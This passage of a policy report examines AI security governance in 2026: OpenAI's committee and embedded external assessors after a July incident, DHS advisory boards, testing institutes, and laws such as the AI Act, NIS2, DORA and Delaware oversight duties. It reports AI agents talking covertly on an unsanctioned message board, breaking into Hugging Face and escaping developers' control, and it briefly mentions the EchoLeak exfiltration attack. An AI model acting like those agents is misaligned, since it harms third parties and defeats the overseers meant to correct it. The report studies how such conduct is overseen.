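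Later that month OpenAI addressed the gap exposed in July. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. This would move the checkpoint from release to training. OpenAI called these early guidelines and was still working on a framework to turn them into rules. Until it says who has to accept a safety case and who can reject one, developers could write one without anyone deciding whether training should continue.

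OpenAI also promised to review how outside organisations test its models, including OpenAI's procedures for reporting and escalating incidents.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

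Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule on confidential information while telling an outside evaluator something it needs to know. Whether dismissal was fair depends on what the information was and whether there was a permitted way to share it, and outsiders can't check either point. The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That harm doesn't depend on who was right, because other employees see only that people who dealt with an outside evaluator lost their jobs.

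OpenAI had rules that should have helped in such a case. In its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI promises to protect staff who act in good faith from retaliation. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, welcomed the policy's separate category for AI safety concerns. Such concerns can lead to a review by senior leaders and potentially by the Safety and Security Committee, though a committee review is not guaranteed. The committee depends on safety staff to tell it things that executives leave out, so it has good reason to examine any dismissal of a safety researcher itself and publish whether it agrees.

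### Outside assessors with a line to the committee

Outside evaluators had worked under tight restrictions before the summer. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's published evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This was typical of the industry, since none of the twelve frameworks in Stelling and colleagues' study contained a commitment to let outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference.

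In September, after the break-in and a similar pledge from Anthropic, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later OpenAI published seven principles for such assessments, in one of which it asks for time to fix problems before the assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations whose staff would work inside the company for a limited time: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers.

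Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the six-week pilot. Transluce takes no payment and controls the text of its report. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the refusals affected its conclusions.

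If the two sides disagree, Transluce first goes to its contact person at OpenAI. It can then escalate to executives and the Safety and Security Committee and, if the dispute continues, go to the committee directly. The committee also receives the full, unredacted report. The arrangement could be the autumn's most useful change for the committee, because it provides the committee's first regular source of information that does not pass through management. If Transluce's staff found agents using an unsanctioned message board, they could tell Kolter the same day.

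Transluce's published terms for the procedure set no deadline for a decision, so in a six-week pilot a dispute over access could easily last longer than the work it concerns. The committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, so there is no outside arbiter. Because Transluce cannot publish results on internal models, the public will learn least about the kind of system that caused the trouble in July.

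Several researchers thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Access to employees matters because they can tell assessors what they have failed to ask about. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

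Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives OpenAI credit for choosing credible organisations and letting them study important questions. He also thinks it appears to be retreating from Altman's pledge by describing the programme as a fulfilment of its commitments under the White House Accord. The agreements he quotes give the four organisations quite different roles. METR will set its own priorities, within agreed access, when it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find problems, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work, so the word "assessor" fits it less well than it fits METR.

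On the day of the announcement, California sued OpenAI. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state called the attack on Hugging Face a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state's attorney general had helped negotiate the committee's powers a year earlier, but those powers had not prevented the failure over which the state was now suing.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research, an internal use that release rules do not cover.

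Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, it is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer delaying its main training without an immediate public scandal, though it came after four disclosed intrusions. The benefit may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

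The chief executive made the announcement, and the trust's part in it is unclear. Version 3 of the scaling policy had dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, so Anthropic was free to keep training. If the chief executive can pause training at his own discretion, he can also resume it unless the directors overrule or replace him.

### Did oversight correct itself, or react to publicity?

People who think the system corrected itself can point to what OpenAI did in the four months after July. It slowed its training for a time, put a critic on the committee, drafted safety requirements for training runs and gave outsiders a direct line to the committee. Most of these changes address the stage at which the failure happened. According to Kolter's testimony, the committee had also delayed models before anyone outside knew of a problem, and OpenAI's staff paused the long-running model on their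 own initiative. Defenders can also argue that a body overseeing a new technology will miss things at first, and that it is much better to learn from a break-in that did limited damage than from a disaster.

The dates are the main evidence for the less flattering reading. OpenAI's staff noticed agents communicating in May, linked suspicious activity to the test in June and repaired a crashed server in July, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed. The broad changes came after 21 July, once the events were public. Some of these changes also had other causes. An agreement with California required the new director, and Anthropic had already pledged to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI restarted its largest training run 38 days after the disclosure, before Christiano joined the committee.

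The second reading better fits the record of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had enough information to stop the test before anyone outside the company was hurt, and there is no public sign that its governing body took part in the decision to continue. The pause of the long-running model shows that OpenAI could act on a private warning when its staff understood what they were seeing, so better detection may matter as much as a stronger committee. The changes since July are substantive, but nobody can yet tell whether they would work the next time a warning stays inside the company.

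Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee learned of each incident and how it responded. California's lawsuit may reveal this first, because a court can order the company to hand over the briefings and emails.

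## What happened to the public boards that governments set up for AI security?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used to have a public board that investigated serious security failures and published its findings, and a second board that advised the government on AI security. DHS dismissed all members of both boards on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency. If the first board had still existed in 2026, it could have asked OpenAI who knew what before the July break-in, without waiting for a lawsuit.

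### Twenty-two advisers

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board began with an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The Department of Homeland Security announced the board's 22 members on 26 April 2024. The board dealt with AI in critical infrastructure, meaning services such as electricity, pipelines, transport, banking and internet access.

Shepardson's *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board* lists most of the board's members. Thirteen ran large companies, ten of them technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet. The other three ran an airline, an oil company and a defence contractor. The governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and the president's science adviser also had seats. The remaining six members came from civil society and universities, and included the civil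 rights leader Maya Wiley and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

The board had two initial tasks, according to the announcement reprinted in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024). It would recommend ways to adopt AI safely in essential services, and it would give DHS, infrastructure operators and AI companies a place to share information on security risks. The announcement also said the board would advise industry and the broader public. The legal terms in DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) were narrower and limited the board to "solely advisory" duties, which were to give the Secretary of Homeland Security information and advice.

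The secretary chaired the board without a vote, appointed its members and could dismiss them at any time. Every two years, the secretary would decide whether to extend the board. Because the subject was sensitive, DHS exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally makes such committees meet in public and open their records. The exemption was reasonable for a group that might discuss unrepaired weaknesses in a power grid, but it made it hard for outsiders to tell what the members had contributed.

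Joseph Thacker, an engineer and security researcher at the company AppOmni, objected that the board lacked representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for anyone to download and modify. He argued in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* that companies selling closed models could profit by recommending against open ones "for safety reasons". Meta, then the best-known American publisher of downloadable models, had no seat, though IBM, which publishes some of its own models openly, did. Thacker did not show that the board ever gave biased advice. He also expected it to be a useful forum and wanted it to write a practical standard for how companies should handle AI security.

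### One voluntary framework

The board first met in early May 2024. Afterwards the secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, said members saw civil rights as "part and parcel" of safety, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as 'Part and Parcel'*. The board planned to meet every quarter, so it would have met only three or four times before the dismissals.

The board's main product, a DHS framework for AI in critical infrastructure, came out on 14 November 2024, nine days after the presidential election. DHS developed it in response to the board's finding that organisations needed clearer guidance on who was responsible for what, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. The framework set out separate roles for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector, as Akin Gump's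 *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) explains. This division is useful for a water company that buys an AI system to control its pumps. The cloud provider secures the servers, the developer tests the model for dangerous behaviour, and the water company decides which pumps the system may control and monitors its performance.

The law firm Morrison Foerster considered the framework targeted and practical. Its use was voluntary, and the board's members had only 67 days left in their posts to persuade others to adopt it.

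### The dismissals and the reasons for them

In a memo of 20 January 2025, the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of DHS advisory committees with immediate effect. He cited "eliminating the misuse of resources" and making sure that the department's work put national security first. A DHS spokesperson later added a political reason, promising in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* not to tolerate committees whose agendas undermined national security, "the President's agenda" or Americans' constitutional rights. The spokesperson did not name any such committee in the statement.

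Some people outside the administration found the dismissals unremarkable. Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, argued that new leaders should be able to choose new members or decide whether a board was the right tool. Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Cybersecurity Dive that replacing members is fairly standard when administrations change, though she regretted any delay to an ongoing investigation.

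Critics thought the administration wanted committees that would agree with it. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on Green's committee, described an attempt to fill seats with loyalists. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who had worked with two DHS committees, predicted the same in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025). He recalled a form with a voluntary question about his political affiliation, which the department asked so that it could show its committee was balanced. A colleague who answered "liberal Democrat" still got a seat. In Bellovin's experience, officials sometimes ignored the committees' advice, but party politics never interfered.

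DHS closed the AI board, although both sides had assumed that the committees would continue with new people and the memo had invited dismissed members to reapply. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on the same day as the memo, so the board's only remaining legal basis was the secretary's general power to create advisory committees. On 19 February Trump ordered his advisers to identify unnecessary government bodies. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then ended the board and seven other bodies effective 7 March, 46 days after the memo. DHS found that closing them was in the department's best interest, but did not assess the work of any of the eight.

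The argument about resources is weak for boards like these, whose members mostly have other jobs. There is a better argument for closing the AI board, though it doesn't apply to the investigating board. The AI board had produced one voluntary framework in nine months, and an administration that rejected its founding order had little use for its advice.

### What an investigation can find out

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) also began with an executive order by Biden. DHS set it up in February 2022, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, managed and funded it, according to MeriTalk. Its members were government officials and private experts such as Heather Adkins, a security vice-president at Google. They studied major incidents and recommended improvements. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that the board completed three investigations and that its members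 were volunteers with no regulatory or enforcement powers.

The CSRB could not give orders either, but unlike the AI board, it started from a particular failure and collected evidence on it. Its 2024 report on Microsoft shows why this difference matters.

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, and stole tens of thousands of emails from the State Department. They had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft's systems use to confirm users' identities, and used it to get into other people's mailboxes. That September Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. Microsoft later found it had no evidence for this explanation, but corrected its public account only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board reported that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

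The State Department's own staff had discovered the theft, using detailed logs that Microsoft sold at the time only with a more expensive licence. An advisory board might have recommended good logging in general terms, but it took an investigation to establish that customers with a cheaper licence could not have seen the same signs of the attack.

The report blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors" and called the company's security culture inadequate. SecurityWeek credits the report with major changes at Microsoft. Embarrassment and the risk of losing government contracts also gave the company reasons to change, but a public finding from an official body made the problem harder to play down. The AI board had no mandate to conduct such an inquiry, and Microsoft's chief executive was one of its members.

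An investigating board can have conflicts of interest too. Google competes with Microsoft, so a Google executive's judgement of Microsoft would have been open to challenge. A board like this needs rules on when members step aside. The CSRB also could not compel testimony, so it depended on companies to cooperate, and a company with more to hide might have refused.

The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to China who had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies, when its members were dismissed. Mark Montgomery, also of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told The Record that losing the board's private-sector expertise could have an operational impact. Bellovin called removing the members during that investigation "seriously counterproductive". He had long wanted the board to be independent of DHS, like the National Transportation Safety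 Board, which investigates air crashes and is separate from the agency that regulates aviation. An investigator may have to find fault with the regulator's own rules, which is difficult if the regulator appoints the investigator.

The CSRB was not among the eight bodies that DHS closed in March. Troy Edgar, the department's incoming deputy secretary, had told senators in February that DHS would reconstitute the board "at the right time", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Four Democratic senators asked DHS to restore it in May, in a letter published in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025). There was no public sign of a new board by late 2026. That left OpenAI, METR and, later, California's lawyers to investigate OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

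### Who did what in December 2026?

| Body | What it does | Security remit | Legal basis and budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | Tests and advises | Cyber, biological and chemical risks from advanced models, backdoors in foreign ones, and voluntary security guidance | A decision by the Commerce Department. $10 million a year |
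| UK AI Security Institute | Tests and advises | Cyberattacks, weapons, crime and loss of control over AI | A decision by ministers. About $80 million a year |
| EU AI Office | Commands, within the limits of the AI Act, and can test | Protection of the most capable general models against theft and attack, and reports of serious incidents | The AI Act. Part of the European Commission's budget |
| European AI Board | Coordinates and advises | Consistent application of the AI Act, including its security rules, across member states | The AI Act. Member states send the representatives |
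| US Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates | Early warnings from AI companies about breaches and other failures | An announcement by the president and a charter |

CAISSI has been doing its present work longer than any of the other American bodies. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its latest name reflects the government's new term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its remit is to test models under voluntary agreements and help write voluntary standards. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an unusual role for an organisation that tests the same technology for danger.

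In May 2026 the centre reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had also renegotiated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But a month later Trump gave the most sensitive decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency. Under the White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA's director decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. NIST, the centre's parent agency, is only one of those consulted on the process. These provisions may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, so a developer can decline to give access without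 breaking the order.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Officials hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of NIST has filled in since. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

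ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) presents both views of this closer relationship. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Publishing the findings would be the best protection against interference, but by August Congress was asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The centre still issues guidance, though guidance doesn't show a hospital or a bank how a particular model performed. NIST's list of the centre's work includes new practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI, the stage at which the developers' failures occurred in the summer. A draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

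The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with about eight times the money. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the science and technology ministry, and took its present name in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. It tests advanced models before and after release with the developers' consent and publishes much of its research, but it cannot stop a release or fine a company.

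The EU's AI Office is the only one of the five that can force a company to act. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks, protect the models and their hardware against attack, and report serious incidents. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these rules, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. The European AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, advises the Commission and helps coordinate national authorities, but has no such powers over companies.

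### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, after several months of reports that AI agents had escaped their developers' control. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group coordinates federal policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice-president and the Treasury secretary are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

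The force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) describes its first steps in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including cybersecurity and control over models. One of its vice-chairs will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. Its leaders told companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but they discussed no new laws or rules at the first official meeting.

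This threat may be stronger than it sounds, because some of the leaders have powers in their other jobs. The FTC can sue a company that deceives customers about its security, and the Pentagon can stop buying from it. Neither power was designed for a developer that learns in June that its agents are misbehaving and tells nobody until July. A company that reports late has broken a political promise, so the government would have to find some other rule it had broken to act against it.

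In September, AI chief executives signed an accord at the White House that Trump has called "morally binding". Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that six frontier developers take part, and that Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises such organisations in finance. The law generally requires brokers to belong to one, and the organisation can fine or expel them. Without a similar law, an AI organisation would lose its power over any developer that chose to leave.

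### Which bodies survive?

The two DHS boards were easy to stop because they depended on decisions that the next administration could reverse. But a legal basis may not be enough to keep a board working. The CSRB's founding order outlasted the dismissals, and DHS did not include the board in the March closures, but it could not investigate anything without members. A law protecting such a board would have to limit the reasons for dismissing members as well as create the seats. Even a committee created by statute can be closed. Bellovin writes that Congress created the Homeland Security Science and Technology Advisory Committee, on which he served, but by 2025 DHS classed it as discretionary and closed it along with the AI board.

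CAISI survived, although it had no more legal protection than the DHS boards. It probably helped that influential people found it useful. It gave developers a single point of contact in government and a tester without power to punish them, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The new administration could also redirect it towards competition with China and present the result as its own. The centre's staff kept a testing programme, but had to accept that each administration rewrote their remit. The change of government in Britain was less disruptive for the British institute. A Conservative prime minister founded it, and the Labour government elected in 2024 kept it, renamed it and continued its technical work.

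A small budget does little to protect a public body and limits what it can do. If CAISSI split its entire $10 million annual budget evenly across its work with the five developers that have agreements with it, it would have $2 million for each and nothing left for foreign models or guidance. As its resources shrink, it depends more on developers for access and often for technical help.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest protection, because the European Parliament and the member states would have to change the law to take away its role. The Commission still decides how many people work there and how hard they press companies, so enforcement could weaken even if no one abolished the office. In the United States, a president who takes office in January 2029 could dissolve the Super Intelligence Force and reverse the June order on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's AI order. Bills before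 Congress would give a federal AI regulator a statutory basis, but none had become law by early December 2026.

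## Does any law or agreement require such a body?

No law in force in the United States or the European Union in December 2026 requires an ordinary company to set up a governing body for AI security. Large US government agencies must have an AI governance board, and six leading AI companies have promised a board committee. Most other rules assign duties to an existing board of directors, or require a procedure or a public statement, and let the company decide who does the work.

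| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 | The 24 largest federal agencies | A body (an AI governance board) and a chief AI officer | In force |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies | A body (an independent board committee) | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Model developers that sign it | Allocated responsibilities, most simply through a board committee | A voluntary way to meet binding duties |
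| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of those systems | Named people and a process | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU directive NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in critical sectors | Security duties for the existing management body | In force through national laws |
| EU regulation DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | More detailed duties for the existing management body | In force since January 2025 |
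| Delaware's duty of oversight | Directors of companies incorporated there | A process for bringing serious risks to the board | In force, through court decisions |
| US securities regulator's cyber rule | Listed companies | Disclosure | In force since 2023 |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | A process and disclosure | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | A process and disclosure | Takes effect in January 2027 |

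### Governance boards in US agencies

In March 2024 Shalanda Young, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gave large federal agencies 60 days to convene an AI governance board. OMB is the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Its memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), required each agency's deputy secretary to chair the board and its chief AI officer to be vice-chair. The full board had to meet at least twice a year and include senior officials from more than a dozen fields, including cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, procurement, budget and law. Agencies were also to consider adding someone from the inspector general's office, which audits the agency.

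The Trump administration replaced this memorandum on 3 April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, but kept the boards. Agencies had 90 days to convene one, with the same chair and vice-chair. Cybersecurity kept its guaranteed seat, but procurement now has one only "when relevant", and the section on the boards no longer mentions the inspector general or a minimum number of meetings. Both memoranda let an agency use an existing committee. No later memorandum appears to have replaced M-25-21.

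As a deputy secretary, the chair outranks both the head of security and the head of the programme that would use the tool, and so has the authority over both that a governing body needs. The chief AI officer's position as vice-chair is more awkward, because the official whom Vought describes as a champion of the agency's AI goals also oversees compliance with the risk rules.

The board must "coordinate and govern" issues related to the agency's use of AI, but M-25-21 doesn't require it to approve individual systems. Agencies must let trained officials accept risks at the "lowest appropriate level". AI is considered high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For each high-impact system, an agency must test the system, have someone outside the project review the impact assessment, and obtain the signature of the person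 accepting the risk. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. Only the chief AI officer, who must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, can waive a requirement.

This definition could miss a serious security risk. An assistant that summarises an official's email makes no decisions about anyone's rights, so it may not count as high-impact, even if an outsider could use it to steal the official's files, as in the EchoLeak attack. The agency would still have to authorise the assistant under its general rules for information systems, but Vought treats that authorisation as separate from the decision to accept AI risk. A good board would consider both decisions together, though M-25-21 does not require it to. The memorandum also excludes AI used as part of national security systems, which have their own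 rules.

There is more evidence that agencies appointed people than that their boards did anything. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, at least 57 agencies had named chief AI officers by July 2024. Agencies must publish compliance plans every two years until 2036, along with yearly inventories of their AI uses and summaries of any waivers. OMB can therefore ask an agency who sits on its board, which systems it has exempted and why. But there seems to be no public count of how many boards meet or how many systems they have stopped, and a compliance plan can be accurate even if the board has never rejected a system.

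### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets different rules for ordinary uses of AI, high-risk uses and general-purpose models. Most business assistants fall outside the high-risk category. The boiler company's email agent probably would too if the company operated in the EU, even though it could leak 300,000 customers' records. A tool that scores job applicants is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment among the uses that can seriously affect people's lives.

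For a high-risk system, a deployer must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. A provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, has more duties, including managing risks throughout the system's life and protecting it against attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Its quality management system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

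Under these rules, an official could ask an employer who oversaw its recruitment tool, what training that person had, and whether they could switch it off. The official could also ask the provider which manager was responsible for security. Neither company would need a committee to answer, but the requirement that the person overseeing the tool have authority is valuable, because an employer would break the rule by giving the job to a junior analyst whom the recruitment director could ignore.

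None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Companies wanted more time because the technical standards were late. The delay means that an employer that bought a recruitment tool in 2024 will have used it for three years or more before it has to name anyone under the Act.

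By contrast, the duties on general-purpose models that the EU's AI Office enforces, such as reducing serious ("systemic") risks, have applied since August 2025.

### The code of practice for model developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains one way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter is the closest thing in European rules to a requirement for a governing body. Developers that sign it commit to allocating four responsibilities:

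- Oversight of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. A committee of the board can do this, such as its risk or audit committee, or an independent council.
- Ownership of the risks, by executives in charge of the work that creates them, such as research and product development.
- Support and monitoring, by at least one executive who is not in charge of that work.
- Assurance, for example by the head of internal audit, with help from outside where appropriate.

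A company that makes all four assignments in this way is presumed to have met the commitment. It can choose another arrangement, but then has to show that it works. A small developer can assign oversight mainly to one board member instead of a committee.

OpenAI reorganised in the summer of 2026 and put its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety. If that person were the only executive monitoring systemic risk, OpenAI would not have the separation between ownership and monitoring that the code describes. It could still comply if an executive with no responsibility for research did the monitoring. The Commission, unlike the public, has the power to ask OpenAI who does the monitoring.

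OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign but is still bound by the Act, so it has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The code also commits its signatories to give enough resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk, and not to retaliate against workers who share concerns about such risk with the authorities.

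### Duties on management in NIS2 and DORA

For many European companies, general security law matters more than the AI Act. NIS2 is a directive on cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport, health, water and digital services. Its Article 20 requires an organisation's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. National law must allow the management body to be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. The body's members must also take training in identifying risks and judging security practices.

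NIS2's duties cover the networks and information systems an organisation uses, including an LLM assistant connected to a hospital's records, though it does not require a separate policy for AI. The required measures include the security of suppliers. After a leak, a regulator could ask the hospital's directors when they approved the measures protecting the records, whether anyone had told them about the assistant, and what training they had taken. Having left the matter to the IT department would be a poor defence, because directors can delegate the work but must approve the measures themselves.

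NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws. Many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them, and the date from which directors faced these duties therefore varies by country.

DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, applies directly in every member state and goes into more detail. A bank's management body is ultimately responsible for managing IT risks. It must set the bank's tolerance for those risks, approve its policy on technology suppliers, provide a budget, and review the internal audit plans. It must also set up reporting channels so that it learns of planned material changes at suppliers.

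Most of the duties of a governing body for AI security appear on this list, although DORA does not single out AI. Suppose a vendor replaces the model behind the assistant that a bank's loan officers use, and the new model reveals one customer's income to another. A supervisor could ask the directors how the bank learned of the change, who judged whether it was material, and whether the risk was within the tolerance they had set. A bank that had assigned no one to answer these questions would have trouble defending itself, even though no rule required it to have an AI committee. DORA also requires most financial firms to keep the function that controls technology risk suitably independent of the people who run the systems.

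The weakness of both laws is that a board can meet them with a general security report that covers AI in half a page. That may be enough for a bank with a few AI drafting assistants, but not for one whose AI agents can move money.

### Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty of oversight that courts developed from a 1996 case, *Caremark*. Directors can be personally liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system to alert them to serious risks, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Poor judgement alone doesn't make them liable, and shareholders who sue on these grounds usually lose.

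*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an exception that got past the first stage. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and managers had no instructions to report food safety problems to the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholder's claim proceed. The lack of a committee was part of the evidence that the board had not tried to oversee food safety, though the court did not decide that every food company needs one.

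The SolarWinds case shows how little board oversight may be enough to avoid liability. Hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates, which thousands of customers installed. SolarWinds had assigned cybersecurity to board committees, but according to the shareholders' complaint, the board heard nothing from them about it for more than two years. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022 because a committee's poor oversight did not prove bad faith. The court also doubted whether directors could be liable for failing to guard against a business risk when the company had broken no law.

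These decisions give directors a reason to create a committee but little reason to make it effective. A frontier developer's board that never discussed whether its AI agents could attack other companies would be in a similar position to Blue Bell's. Having a committee, even one that rarely met, would put the board closer to SolarWinds' position, and it would probably win in court. The court's doubt about liability for business risk may help AI companies less as legislatures pass AI laws, because directors who knowingly let a company break the law have a much weaker defence.

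Shareholders who have a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing can ask to inspect a company's records. In 2025 Delaware limited this right mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. If the minutes never mention AI security, the omission can become evidence. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so their directors have a duty of oversight under its law, whether or not the companies' shares are publicly listed.

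### What listed companies must disclose

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule in July 2023 that requires listed companies to report each year on how they oversee cybersecurity risks. A company must describe how its board oversees these risks, name any board committee responsible, and explain how that committee learns about them. It must also describe management's role, including which executives or committees are responsible and what expertise they have. The SEC dropped a proposal to make companies disclose which directors were experts in cybersecurity.

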